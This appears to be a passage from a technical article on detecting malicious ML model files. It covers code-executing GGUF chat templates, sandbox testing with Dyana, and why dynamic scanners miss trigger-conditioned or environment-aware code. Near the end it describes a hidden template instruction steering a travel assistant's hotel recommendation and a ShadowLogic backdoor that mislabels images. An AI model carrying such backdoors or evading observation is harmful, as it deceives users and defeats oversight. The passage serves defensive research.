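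RE-MOAT has a gap for SavedModel, because it has no list for TensorFlow's loading phase, when a model's initialisers can already write files.

A GGUF file can contain a chat template, which is a program, although most current loaders give it no access to the operating system. Ali and Case overlook this when they describe GGUF as a weights-only format. A defender can observe a GGUF model as it runs by using Dyana, a sandbox described in Dreadnode's *Loaders*. Dyana can run a local model through Ollama in an isolated container without a network connection and record what happens. But a template that does nothing in Ollama may run Python in an old version of llama-cpp-python, so a defender should test a model with the same loader and version that the company uses.

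### What running a model can't reveal

A dynamic scanner records only the parts of a model that run during the test. Suppose an image classifier reads a private file only when the picture contains a red square. A random test image is very unlikely to contain one, so the scanner would record nothing unusual. A static scanner would still find ReadFile in the graph, because it reads both branches of a condition. Code can also wait for a certain date or check whether it is running in a test environment. Digregorio and colleagues say that RE-MOAT has no defence against models designed to avoid observation, though they know of no published model that does so.

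A model may also need something the test environment lacks. An ONNX model with a custom operator won't load without the operator's library, and one with an EPContext node may need particular hardware. A TFSMLayer may point to a SavedModel in another folder. If labels.txt is missing, the scanner can record the attempt to open it but not what the classifier would have done with its contents. In these cases the scanner should report an incomplete test. RE-MOAT rightly excluded models with missing packages from its results instead of counting them as harmless.

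ModelShield and RE-MOAT run on Linux, so they can miss code that works only on Windows. Even on Windows, running Mir2k's GGUF models wouldn't have started their trojan, because a user had to copy a command from the model's answer. A static scanner can find that trojan on any system by counting the unexplained bytes.

Some harmful model behavior involves no unusual system calls. Digregorio and colleagues point out that matrix operations make no system calls, and a language model chooses its words mainly through matrix operations. If Ana asks her travel assistant about Vienna, the software makes the same kinds of system call whether the model recommends the Hotel Bellevue because of a hidden instruction or a different hotel on its merits. A ShadowLogic backdoor that makes an image classifier label a dog as a tench doesn't change the kinds of system call either. Both research teams limited their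 work to attacks on the computer, so their detection rates don't cover these cases. Finding a hidden instruction requires examining the template, the prompt it produces or the model's answers.
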